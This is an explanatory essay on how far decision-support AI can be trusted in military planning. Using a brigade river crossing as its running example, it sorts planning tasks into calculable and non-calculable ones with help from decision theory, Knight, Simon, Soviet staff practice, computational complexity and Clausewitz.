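# Decision-support AI in military planning: what it can be trusted with, and where calculation fails

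## Military planning and the systems that support it

In military planning, a commander and staff turn a mission from a higher headquarters into orders that their units can carry out. A decision-support system is software that provides information, proposes options or ranks them for a human, who then decides. Armed forces use such software for maintenance, supply, personnel, intelligence and operations planning. More and more of it consists of learned systems, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

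A brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might be ordered to cross a river and seize ground on the far side while an enemy force holds that bank. The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Gap-Crossing Operations* (2008) follows this kind of operation through every stage of planning. Its worked example is a division, the next formation up, but the Army applies the same fundamentals to a brigade. Engineers now have a later publication for the procedures, *Combined Arms Mobility*. The Army's *Sustainment for Echelons Above Brigade Engineer Operations* names it as the reference for breaches and river crossings.

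Troops can cross a river only as fast as boats, rafts and bridges carry them. The defender brings up reserves in the meantime, so both sides race to build up forces on the far bank. In an invented example, six rafts each carry two vehicles and take 12 minutes for a round trip. They move 60 vehicles an hour, so a brigade with 900 vehicles needs 15 hours to cross. If a stronger current stretches the round trip to 18 minutes, the rate falls to 40 an hour and the crossing takes 22.5 hours. An enemy armored reserve that arrives after four hours then meets 160 vehicles instead of 240. The staff can measure or look up nearly everything in this example, but the reserve's arrival time depends partly on what an enemy commander decides.

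### Levels of war

The crossing itself belongs to the tactical level, where forces plan and fight battles and engagements. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), an engagement typically involves a brigade or something smaller and lasts minutes or hours, while divisions and corps fight battles over days or months. (The Army released a newer edition in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025) noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*.)

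The operational level sits above the tactical level and covers campaigns and major operations. Planners there connect the fighting to the aims of the war. They ask why the army should cross a river rather than go around it, which divisions should go first, and what the bridgehead will be used for.

Those aims come from the strategic level, which the U.S. Army divides in two. At the national level, the government sets policy goals and decides how to combine diplomatic, economic, informational and military means. At the theater level, a combatant commander, the officer responsible for American forces in a region, turns that policy into a regional strategy. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) uses a simpler three-level scheme and describes military strategy as a plan that connects an end with the means to reach it.

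The boundaries between levels of planning are loose, and some commanders act at more than one level. But planning horizons, methods and products differ a great deal from one level to another. A raft schedule and a decision to widen a war are both plans, so a claim that software "can plan" means little until somebody names the level.

Even a single crossing is planned by several headquarters. The corps normally identifies the need for the crossing and allocates bridging equipment, the division analyzes the terrain and makes a rough plan, and the brigade works out the details. Bridging equipment is scarce enough that its allocation can determine which plans are possible. For an exercise that Defense News described in *Bridging the gap* (2023), the Army placed an entire engineer brigade under the 1st Cavalry Division so that the division could get about 20,000 soldiers and their armor across.

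### The planning process

American staffs plan using a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook that accompanies the main planning manual, stresses that the procedure needs the commander's involvement and a staff that has mastered it.

Planning begins with receipt of mission, when the order arrives from higher headquarters. A brigade's order may be to take a ridge that lies beyond a river, with no mention of the river. Crossing the river is then an implied task, which the staff has to identify.

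In mission analysis, the second step of the planning process, the staff works out what the commander and the next two headquarters up are trying to achieve, which tasks follow, what units and equipment are available, what limits apply and how much risk is acceptable. For a river crossing, engineers convert terrain data into crossing rates. They need the river's width, which determines a raft's round-trip time, as well as its depth, banks, approach roads and current. The U.S. Army lets them measure the current by timing a floating stick and has them multiply the result by 1.5 for planning, because the flow varies across the river.

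Alongside the engineers, intelligence officers carry out what the Army calls intelligence preparation of the battlefield. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide this into evaluating the battlespace, analyzing it, assessing enemy capabilities and analyzing what the enemy may do. At the river, this produces a map of where the defenders probably are, where their artillery and counterattack forces are, and where the line looks weak. Reconnaissance then checks the map. Park and colleagues warn that a plan built on a wrong forecast of the enemy can fail however well the rest of it fits together. Similarly, the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which publishes handbooks based on field experience, says that errors made early in the overall planning procedure do more and more damage as planning goes on.

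In the third step the staff develops courses of action, which are complete candidate plans for carrying out the mission. For the river crossing, each plan needs crossing areas, a timeline, and boundaries that include the ground from which the brigade can hold off a counterattack. The staff usually works backward and iteratively. It sketches how to take the final objective, checks whether forces would build up on the far bank fast enough to do it, and only then fills in the tactics of the crossing. Rules of thumb keep the sketches realistic. For example, a brigade making the main attack generally needs two sites for assault boats or swimming vehicles and at least two more for rafts or bridges.

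In the fourth step, officers analyze the courses of action in a war game. They play each one against the enemy's likely reactions and look for a counter to each reaction. The engineer adds other kinds of problems: a site that takes longer to open than planned, a damaged exit road, a lost raft, or a change in the river. Heavy rain can change the river, and so can an enemy who controls a dam upstream.

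The staff then compares the candidate courses of action. At brigade level, it assesses how well each one copes with enemy responses, supports the missions that follow the crossing, leaves the commander flexibility and provides spare crossing sites. These criteria conflict with each other. For example, keeping one bridge in reserve makes a plan safer but slower. The commander decides how much speed to give up for safety and approves one course of action, often with changes.

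During orders production, planners turn the choice into instructions. They first used quick standard figures for the crossing calculations, and they now repeat them in detail and write a schedule that gives each unit its place and time. The finished plan still leaves some decisions for later. The U.S. Army's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings* lists several, including when to start the assault, begin rafting, change over to full bridges and open two-way traffic.

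### Four kinds of decision-support system

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems by purpose into those that describe a situation, those that predict, and those that recommend an action. When a staff must decide how far to rely on an answer, it also helps to know how the software produces it. Most systems work in one of four ways.

A rule-based tool takes a few stated facts and applies instructions that a person wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer who doubts the result can read the rule. A tool for the river might take the number of forward brigades and return the number of bridges to request, using the Army's planning standard of two for each brigade. Rule-based tools cannot account for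 anything the rule's author left out.

An optimizer needs more from its user: a list of choices, a set of limits, and a single measure of what counts as better. It then searches for the combination of choices that scores best within the limits. Suppose the staff wants the whole brigade across as early as possible. Let vᵢ be the number of vehicles in unit i, let rⱼ be the vehicles per hour that site j can pass, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if unit i uses site j and 0 if it does not. Every unit must use exactly one site, and the last vehicle is across after

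T = maxⱼ ( Σᵢ vᵢxᵢⱼ / rⱼ ) hours.

For a problem this small, the optimizer can find the assignment with the smallest T and prove that it is the minimum. But a fuel truck and a tank count equally in T. If the brigade will face a counterattack in the fourth hour, the commander may prefer a plan that gets the tanks over first, even if it finishes later. The optimizer will not return that plan unless the staff writes the preference into the measure. The rates rⱼ are also inputs, and if one is wrong, the optimizer's answer will be exact for those rates but not for the real crossing.

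To run a simulation, the user supplies a starting position, a plan for each side, and rules for movement, detection and losses. The model then produces a course of events. If some rules involve chance, the user runs the model many times and gets a spread of outcomes, which shows, for example, how often the bridgehead survives the first night. Park and colleagues point to models that represent individual soldiers or units and include leadership, morale and training. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, including those about the enemy's behavior, but it does not choose a plan by itself.

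To build a learned system, developers collect past cases as examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match those examples. Given a new case, the system then produces a label, a number, a ranking or a text. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from rules that developers write to patterns that training extracts from data, with uses that range from spotting vehicles in sensor feeds to drafting briefings.

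Language models are learned systems that read and produce text. In their basic training, they learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A staff officer can give one the division's order, the commander's guidance and an intelligence summary, and ask for three courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system built for this task. A language model accepts almost any request, including ones that no formula covers, but it may write a fluent paragraph about a crossing timeline without calculating how long the crossing would take.

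Products often combine several kinds of system. An image classifier might locate usable stretches of riverbank, an optimizer might assign units to them, and a language model might write the order. Park and colleagues propose a mixed architecture that they hope will combine the readable logic of rules with the adaptability of learned components. Anyone judging such a product has to ask which component produced each part of the answer.

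### How a learned system generalizes, and where it fails

Suppose engineers want software that predicts how long a raft will take to cross. They have records of n earlier crossings. Record k holds a description xₖ (width, current, load) and the time yₖ that the crossing took. The system is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Training searches for the parameters that make the average error over the records as small as possible:

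(1/n) Σₖ L( f(xₖ; θ), yₖ ),

where L is a penalty that grows with the gap between the predicted time and the real one. Nobody tells the system how water pushes on a raft. If training goes well, the parameters capture enough of the regularity in the records to give good answers for rivers that are not among them. That is generalization. If training goes badly, the parameters fit accidents of the particular records and the system does poorly on new ones. This is overfitting, which Gallitelli counts among the main risks of these systems in military planning, along with their opacity.

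Developers guard against overfitting by holding some records back and testing the system on them. This test shows only how the system performs on cases that resemble those records. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. A low error on the held-back records does not limit how large the error can be after such a shift.

A trained predictor can fail when its inputs fall outside the range of its training examples. The U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned for Gap Crossing High MLC Vehicles* describes a trial in which rain washed ice, tires and fallen trees into the river, and sticks clogged the first bridging boat within minutes. Because of the ice and debris, and the lack of a crane operator, the team canceled the tests that were to follow. A predictor trained on crossings in clear water would still return a crossing time for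 these conditions, and unless its developers had built in a check for unfamiliar inputs, nothing would mark the estimate as unreliable. A hand-written formula would also be wrong here, but an engineer reading it could see that it has no term for debris.

The other way is harder to notice because the inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed. If bridging trucks near a site have always preceded a crossing there, a system that forecasts enemy moves will give the trucks a lot of weight. An enemy who suspects this can park trucks at the wrong site. In war, unlike in forecasting a river, people cause a good part of the distribution shift deliberately.

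Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy, and Wood and colleagues mention it as an advantage of learned systems when conditions change. But retraining requires new examples with known outcomes, and for some tasks these hardly exist. American forces have not made a contested river crossing against an opponent of similar strength since the Second World War, according to research summarized in the Association of the United States Army's *Paper Urges Army to Prioritize River Crossing Operations*. Recent American data on such crossings therefore has to come from exercises and simulations, and its distribution differs from that of combat data.

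### Planning, targeting and autonomous weapons

People arguing publicly about military AI often conflate planning, targeting and the use of autonomous weapons. Planning produces a course of action and the orders for it. Targeting matches weapons to particular people or objects to achieve an objective. Nadibaidze and colleagues list its stages as designating, identifying, analyzing, tracking, vetting and approving targets. Once somebody activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

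The river crossing involves all three at different moments. The staff that decides where to cross is planning. The cell that picks out an enemy battery and proposes to shell it is targeting. A munition launched over the far bank to find and strike vehicles by itself is an autonomous weapon. The commander's chance to catch an error differs in each case. A commander may have hours to find the flaw in a crossing plan but minutes to reject a proposed target, and the munition strikes without first making a recommendation that the commander could reject. Wood and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

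Planning and targeting partly overlap. Every course of action includes a plan for artillery fire, and a decision about where to send ammunition affects what the guns can later hit. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that software with no link to a weapon can influence the use of force in this way. Much of the published evidence on decision support concerns targeting, so it applies to planning only where the human task is similar, for instance where an officer has to check a machine's recommendation under time pressure.

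A staff at the river could use software in any of the seven steps. It could use a language model to search the division's order for implied tasks, an optimizer to assign units to sites, a simulation to play out the counterattack, or a learned system to rank the finished plans for the commander. At which of these steps does the staff have good reason to rely on the software?

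## Ways of telling calculable problems from non-calculable ones

A staff has good reason to rely on software for a planning problem if the problem is calculable, meaning that the staff can state its goal, options and relevant quantities in advance and can check the answer. A problem that fails any of these conditions is non-calculable. Much of planning lies between clearly calculable problems, such as scheduling rafts, and clearly non-calculable ones, such as deciding whether to widen a war. Writers in fields from economics to Soviet staff theory have drawn the line in different places. The military historian Martin van Creveld argues that war as a whole resists calculation, but that is a separate question from how to sort the tasks within it.

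### What a calculated decision requires

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose, from a set A of available actions, the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(o(a, s)).

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the staff chooses a, o(a, s) is the resulting outcome, and U is a number for how good that outcome is.

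Suppose the brigade at the river has two plans. The fast plan has a 70% chance of putting a bridgehead on the far bank by noon. The slow plan keeps a bridge in reserve and has an 85% chance of establishing the bridgehead by evening. Let a bridgehead at noon be worth 1, a failed crossing 0, and a bridgehead in the evening some value v in between. The expected value of the fast plan is 0.70 and that of the slow plan is 0.85v, so the slow plan is better if v is above about 0.82. This arithmetic is easy, but v depends on what the division wants the bridgehead for, which cannot be determined from data about rivers or rafts.

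To use the rule, a staff has to supply the actions, states, probabilities, outcomes and utilities. Most disagreements about what can be calculated are about which of these is missing. Software may print a recommendation even when one is missing, because a programmer can fill in a default, such as treating all enemy options as equally likely.

### Known and unknown probabilities

The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), sorted problems by whether anyone can measure the probabilities. He called it risk when the odds follow from the setup, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases, and uncertainty when no group of similar cases exists. One of his examples of risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. Makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles this way, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost.

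Raft breakdowns are like the bottles. Suppose maintenance records show that each of the brigade's six rafts has a 10% chance of failing at the start, independently of the others. The chance that at least five work is 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 88.6%. Five rafts carry 50 vehicles an hour, so the staff can report an 89% chance of getting all 900 vehicles across within 18 hours. The staff have no such record for when the enemy commander will commit his reserve. He makes that decision once, and he wants the brigade to guess wrong.

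Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same distinction to military AI and adds certainty as a separate category. Under certainty, the decision-maker knows the outcome of every option, as with the path of a shell, a route over known terrain or supply over a fixed transport network. Equipment failures, weather and the odds of detecting a target count as risks. Uncertainty covers concealed intentions, new tactics and deception. Ogîgău-Neamțiu concludes that AI does best under certainty, is useful under risk while conditions resemble the training data, and is weakest under uncertainty. The conclusion is argued from published cases, without new measurements.

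The paper is most useful in explaining how a problem can change category. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video can exceed 90% accuracy in good conditions, and its error rate is then a measurable risk. Once the enemy learns what the software looks for, he can use camouflage and decoys, and nobody knows the error rate any longer. The paper puts the F-35 fighter's maintenance software under certainty in one place and under risk in another. Both classifications are defensible, since the software may face familiar wear in peacetime and unfamiliar battle damage in war. Classifying a problem therefore requires stating its conditions, because a label such as "maintenance" is too broad on its own.

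An old objection to Knight's distinction rests on a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a person whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if he had a probability for every event, including events without any record. On this view P always has a value, and an intelligence officer who has to act on a guess of 20% should use 20%. That is reasonable advice for someone who cannot delay the decision. But consistency does not make the 20% accurate, and a single event cannot show whether it was. Being able to check a probability matters more when deciding what to trust to software, so Knight's distinction still holds in a weaker form, between probabilities that can be checked and those that cannot.

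Game theory offers a way to choose without knowing how likely each enemy move is. Suppose the brigade can cross in the north or the south, and the enemy must place his reserve in one of the two. A northern crossing succeeds 30% of the time if the reserve is in the north and 80% if it is in the south. A southern crossing succeeds 70% of the time if the reserve is in the north and 40% if it is in the south. If the brigade picks at random, going north with probability 3/8, it succeeds 55% of the time wherever the reserve is. Ogîgău-Neamțiu objects that classical game theory assumes rational players who know each other's payoffs. That objection is too strong here, because the 55% guarantee holds even against an irrational enemy. The guarantee does require that the four percentages are right and that the enemy has no other move, such as opening a dam.

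### Routine, new and wicked problems

Herbert Simon, who worked on both organizations and early AI, focused on whether an organization has a procedure for a decision more than on probabilities. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), he called a decision programmed if it recurs often enough for the organization to have worked out a routine for it. A nonprogrammed decision is new, poorly structured, or important enough to deserve its own treatment. He saw these as two ends of a continuum. His military example was Eisenhower's decision to invade Normandy. Standard planning techniques covered many of its components, but planners could not combine them until they had a framework of military and political policy.

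In a nonprogrammed decision the set A is usually missing, because the brigade staff has to invent courses of action before anyone can compare their expected utilities. Simon's test also has a weakness here, because an army can make a decision programmed just by writing a procedure for it. The planning standard of two bridges per forward brigade is a procedure, but a staff can follow it perfectly at a river where two bridges are too few.

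In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. They called a problem tame if everyone can tell when it has been solved, as with an equation or a chess problem. They called social policy problems such as street crime wicked. People who disagree about the causes of crime will state the problem differently, and each statement implies its own solution. There is no complete list of possible measures, no point at which the work is finished, and no test that would settle whether a measure was right. Each attempt also has consequences that the planner cannot undo. In terms of the formula, people disagree about U, and A cannot be listed in full.

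A decision to widen a war has all ten of Rittel and Webber's features of wicked problems. A river crossing has some of them. For example, a brigade that fails cannot try again under the same conditions. That alone does not make the crossing non-calculable. Engineers cannot build a bridge twice either, but they can calculate its load because they agree on what the bridge is for and can test its parts. Of the ten features, disagreement about the goal and the lack of a test are the most useful for separating problems that software can handle from problems that it cannot.

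### What Soviet officers gave to algorithms

Soviet officers took up the question of which problems can be calculated because they wanted computers in their headquarters. Druzhinin and Kontorov's *Decision making and automation, concept, algorithm, decision (Soviet view)* (1975), a U.S. Air Force translation of a book published in Moscow in 1972, has the main terms in its title. An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step. According to *Fighting by the Numbers* (Fastabend, 1987), an American officer's account of Soviet practice, the commander devised the concept of the operation himself, his staff tested it by calculation against norms for time, space and relative combat power, and he then made the decision.

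According to Fastabend, the Soviets at first hoped to reduce combat decisions to a mathematical procedure, but later used calculation to support the commander's decision rather than make it. The staff did three kinds of calculation. In a direct calculation, they worked out what given means would achieve, for example that three batteries of 152-mm guns firing on an American platoon position would destroy 65% of it. In an inverse calculation, they worked out the means needed for a given result, such as 12 antitank guns to destroy 90% of an armored company at 1,200 meters. In an optimization, they divided scarce means, such as artillery fire, among several targets. Of the 43 worked examples in a standard Soviet textbook on tactical calculation, 23 concerned movement, where distances and speeds are easiest to measure.

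According to a Soviet article that the CIA (1976) translated, gathering information made up 65 to 75% of the staff's work in preparing a decision for an operation, computation 20 to 25%, and logical analysis 5 to 15%. The article called the logical analysis the foundation of the commander's creative process. On these figures, a machine could take over most of the work and leave the commander's own part largely untouched. A lecture that the CIA (1976) also translated said the purpose of automation was to expand what commanders could do creatively. Zotov (1978), in *The Theory of Logical-Mathematical Research of Military Actions*, went further and proposed using simulation and algorithms to find the best ways of using forces, but only for standard tasks under standard conditions.

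The Soviets thus separated inventing a concept, or proposing a member of A, from testing it by working out its outcomes. This division worked only as well as the norms used in the testing. A norm such as the 65% supplies o(a, s), and if it is wrong, the staff will confirm bad concepts with precise calculations. The Soviet and American armies disagreed about whether such outcomes could be calculated. Fastabend notes that Soviet planners estimated losses and rates of advance from charts based on combat equations, while an American staff college text of the time held that force ratios had no direct relationship with either.

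### Data, judgment and experience

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, classify tasks by their data and the judgment they require. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgment as specifying the payoffs, which is U in the formula. A task's data can be plentiful or sparse, which largely determines whether anyone can estimate P, and its judgment can be either definable in advance or difficult.

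| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | Humans and machines work together: intelligence and planning | Humans have the advantage: strategy and command |

In the top right cell, a machine has a clear goal but too little reliable data, so it pursues the goal using bad predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is a weapon that fires on civilians after a false identification. In the bottom left cell, where they put planning, people have to keep checking whether the data still fit the mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay use medicine to illustrate the effect of judgment. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer could write into the software beforehand, but treatment for diabetes or depression depends so much on the patient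 that a doctor has to weigh each case.

But planning is too broad for a single cell. The brigade's raft schedule belongs in the same cell as logistics, but the choice between speed and safety goes with command. An enemy can also move a task from one column to the other by corrupting the data, or change the problem so that old data no longer apply. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect capable opponents to do both, and in their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they say that good data and clear judgment may be lacking in wartime.

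When a problem falls outside the calculable class, people usually hand it to an experienced officer. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when that is justified. Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They agreed that the environment must offer cues reliably connected with what happens next, and that the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Klein's fire commanders met both conditions, so they could recognize a type of situation and imagine one response through to its end without comparing several. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet both, however confident they feel.

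Kahneman and Klein counted war and poker among the environments that are uncertain but still have valid cues, since better play improves the odds even when it loses. War therefore meets one condition for reliable human judgment. The other condition, feedback, is harder to meet for a contested river crossing, because no serving American officer has made one against an equal opponent. An algorithm would be no better off. Kahneman and Klein thought one worth building only if its makers know which variables matter, can measure success, have many similar cases, and do not expect conditions to change soon, and if the benefit justifies the cost. A contested crossing fails at least two of these tests. The failure of calculation therefore doesn't prove that human judgment will succeed. For some problems there is little reason to trust either, and the sensible response is to prepare for failure, in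 this case by keeping spare bridges and a way to retreat.

### Problems that are well defined but too costly to solve

A staff can fill in every term of the formula and still not get an answer, because searching for the best action takes too long. For example, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways to assign 30 units to four crossing sites. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need more than 36 years to try them all.

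Real optimizers rule out most assignments without trying them and usually finish much sooner than a search of every assignment would, but this isn't guaranteed. Even with two equal sites, deciding whether the vehicles can be split evenly is the partition problem, which Richard Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. For such problems, software can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Approximate answers are often easy to find. Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that if the sites are equal, always sending the largest remaining unit to the site with the least work takes at most a third longer than the best schedule.

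Harder problems arise in automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions. The program describes the world by yes-or-no facts, for example that raft 2 is at the near bank or that the exit road is open. Each action requires some facts and changes others. Fifty facts allow 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve such a problem with a manageable amount of memory, but with every known method the time can grow exponentially as facts are added. The shortest plan can also be exponentially long, so even checking it may take too long. If no action undoes a fact, a program can quickly tell whether a plan exists. River crossings don't meet this condition, because moving a raft off the near bank undoes the fact that it is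 there.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability if the results of actions depend on chance, the planner cannot see the full state of the world, and the plan may be of any length. This holds even though every term in the problem has a definite value. Limiting the plan's length makes the problem solvable in principle.

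These theorems concern the hardest cases and exact answers. Staffs look for a good enough plan by a deadline, which Simon called satisficing. Soviet writers expressed the deadline as an inequality in which the time spent on control plus the time the troops need to act must be less than the time the information stays valid. A rough schedule from Graham's rule may meet this condition when a perfect one would arrive after the enemy's reserve has moved.

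To tell whether a problem is poorly defined or just takes too much computation, a staff can imagine having an infinitely fast computer. The computer would find the best assignment of units to sites, just as it would find the perfect move in chess. The staff would still not know how much a bridgehead by evening is worth or what the enemy commander will decide. Faster computers therefore help with the assignment, but higher headquarters has to decide what the bridgehead is worth, and the staff needs better intelligence to anticipate the enemy commander.

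### The river crossing, task by task

The formula roughly sorts the brigade's work. The entries assume that the engineers have measured the river and that higher headquarters has given a clear mission.

| Task | What is missing | How the staff can check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the crossing time for 900 vehicles | Nothing | Time some raft trips |
| Assign units to sites | Nothing, but an exact search may be slow | Add up the hours at each site |
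| Stock fuel and spare rafts | Nothing in an exercise; P under shelling | Compare the forecast with use |
| Forecast the river level | P, if the enemy holds an upstream dam | Read the gauges |
| Forecast the arrival of the enemy reserve | P for the enemy's decision | Wait for the event, usually too late |
| Devise courses of action | A | War-game them, which cannot reveal every omission |
| Trade speed against safety | U | Ask the commander who sets the aim |
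| Decide whether to fight for the river at all | A, U and part of o | No agreed test |

Splitting a task often shrinks the part that nobody can calculate. The staff can calculate from road maps and vehicle data that an enemy armored reserve 40 kilometers away, moving at 20 kilometers an hour, will arrive two hours after it sets out. It cannot calculate when the enemy commander will give the order, but it can send reconnaissance to watch the road, which will give the brigade up to two hours' warning. The brigade commander can then decide, without predicting the enemy's decision, how many tanks must be across before the risk becomes acceptable.

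Air defense shows how a calculable problem can hide one that is not. Suppose aircraft will attack the bridges and a missile has a 0.7 chance of hitting an aircraft. If the crew fires three, and the shots are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

The shots are independent if one missile's miss doesn't make the next missile more likely to miss. They are not independent if the enemy has a jammer that defeats all three missiles at once. With a 20% chance of jamming, the chance of at least one hit falls from 97.3% to 0.8 × 97.3%, or 77.8%.

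Including the jammer in the calculation also changes the remedy. Under the simple formula, a crew that wants a better chance should fire more missiles. With the jammer included, six missiles give 79.9%, and no number can raise the chance above 80%. A second kind of weapon that the jammer does not affect would help more than another three missiles of the same kind.

The 0.7 may come from hundreds of test firings. The 20% has no comparable source, because the enemy decides whether to jam, and no number of firings without a jammer can show how likely that is. The staff can still work backwards from the required chance of a hit to find out what it needs to judge about jamming, and how precisely. If the commander wants a 90% chance of a hit, three missiles are enough as long as the chance of jamming is below 7.5%. An intelligence officer who could not defend any exact figure may be able to say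 with some confidence that jamming is much more likely than that.

### Questions that nobody has formalized

Knight's distinction and the Soviet division of labor both suggest that someone has to put a problem into a definite form before a machine can work on it. But a language model will answer without that step when an officer asks which implied tasks an order contains or how likely the enemy is to jam. This raises the question of whether such models have opened up a third class of problem, between those with a formula and those that need judgment.

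Tasks with checkable answers but no known rule form a real middle group between calculable and non-calculable problems. They include recognizing vehicles, translating intercepted messages and finding the tasks implied in an order. Image recognition is the best evidence for such a group. Nobody can write down rules that tell a tank from a truck by the brightness of pixels, so by Simon's test the task had no routine that anyone could state. Yet people can label photographs correctly, and a system can learn the distinction from the labels. Learning from examples has separated the ability to write a rule from the ability to check an answer, which used to go together in computing.

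The question about jamming does not belong in that group. If the language model answers 20%, the formula gives 77.8%, which looks as exact as a figure from test firings. An intelligence officer's estimate of 20% has the same defect. Either the model or the officer could earn trust with a track record in which events given a 20% chance happened about one time in five. But staffs rarely see enough enemy decisions of one kind to build such a record, and the enemy may change its habits in the meantime.

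The economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Joshua Gans add "unknown knowns" to the familiar known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*. These are cases in which a prediction looks well supported but is wrong because its users have misunderstood what connects the data with the event. The economists see known knowns, where data are rich, as the best ground for AI. A language model's answer has no reliable label showing the officer which of the four he has.

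Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to learned systems better than the other classifications do, because they concern cues and feedback and do not require anyone to state a rule. A language model trained to predict text can learn a lot about how officers write about river crossings, but much less about which crossings would have worked. Developers can add training on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. For combat, the nearest substitute is a simulation, and the system then learns whatever succeeds in the simulation. Ogîgău-Neamțiu worries that a program that beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated air combat may have depended on perfect sensor information, which a real aircraft would not have.

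How a staff checks a language model has to depend on the question. An ordinary program can check a draft crossing schedule by adding up the rates and looking for units in two places at once. This works no matter who or what wrote the schedule, but it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. For implied tasks, experienced officers can list the tasks in a set of old orders and count how many the model misses. If the model makes no mistakes on 30 orders, its error rate could still be as high as about one order in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 orders without a mistake, and the result holds only for orders like those in the test.

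A staff has neither a complete formal check nor a set of known answers for whole courses of action, so it usually asks experts which plan they prefer. Experts can catch impossible timings and forgotten units, but they can also favor a plan because it is well written. If nobody on the panel has fought across a defended river, the panel's approval shows that the plan resembles what trained officers would write, not that the crossing would succeed.

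## The argument that war cannot be calculated, and the replies

Many military writers hold that war as a whole resists calculation, however well a staff can compute its parts. The idea is older than computers, but writers now use it against AI in command. Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To calculate how a war will go, somebody has to know beforehand which quantities decide it and how they combine.
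2. Some of these quantities, such as soldiers' will to fight and a commander's talent, have no reliable measure before the fighting starts.
3. The enemy thinks, and changes his behavior according to what he expects his opponent to do.
4. Small accidents can grow into large effects.
5. Therefore nobody can calculate the outcome of a war or its overall course.
6. Therefore armies should not rely on software to plan or command it.

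The last step of the argument is the weakest. It assumes that a staff has to foresee how the war will go before software can help it plan, but a brigade can schedule its rafts without knowing who will win. Most of the replies accept that nobody can forecast a war but dispute this step.

### Clausewitz on chance, friction and talent

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer and veteran of the Napoleonic Wars, supplied most of the premises of this argument. He died in 1831 with *On War* unfinished, and regarded only its opening chapter as complete. In that chapter he described war as a changing mixture of passion, chance and policy. He linked passion mainly to the people, chance to the commander and his army, and policy to the government. He thought that any theory that fixed the relation between the three would immediately contradict reality.

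Clausewitz wrote that no other human activity resembles gambling as closely as war does. But a commander lacks the knowledge that a card player has of the deck. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were contradictory, false or doubtful, and he wanted officers to judge them by their probability. In *War Cannot Be Calculated* (2003), Svend Bergstein, a retired Danish lieutenant colonel and former minister for science, reads "probability" here as an everyday word, not a mathematical term. On his reading, Clausewitz told officers to estimate constantly but denied that their estimates could ever be exact.

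Clausewitz used "friction" for the many small troubles that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in war, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. Bergstein's modern example is the fight on Takur Ghar, a mountain in Afghanistan, where seven men died in March 2002. An American commando team planned to land well below the summit and climb to an observation post in the dark. Delays left too little darkness for the climb, so the helicopter flew straight to the ridge. Fighters whom intelligence had missed opened fire, and one man fell from the ramp. Later helicopters brought rescuers to the same ridge because communications had failed.

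Friction is partly calculable. Suppose a river crossing has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of going to plan. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A staff that has measured such failures in exercises can allow for them with extra time and rafts. On Takur Ghar, though, the failures were linked. The delay led to the choice of landing place, and the landing place exposed the gap in the intelligence. Exercise records reveal few of these chains, because the chains depend on where the enemy is.

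Clausewitz's remedy was a commander with a strong will to push through friction and what he called *coup d'œil*, a quick inner grasp of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long reflection. Rapin, in *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil*, interprets this as an extraordinary form of intuition, distinct from the ordinary tact of judgment. Clausewitz thought theory should educate such a mind rather than provide an algebraic formula for use in battle. The Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, writing in the same period, leaned more toward a science of tactics. The review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* places the German military in Clausewitz's school and the American military in Jomini's. This is a simplification, but it fits the American preference for a seven-step planning procedure.

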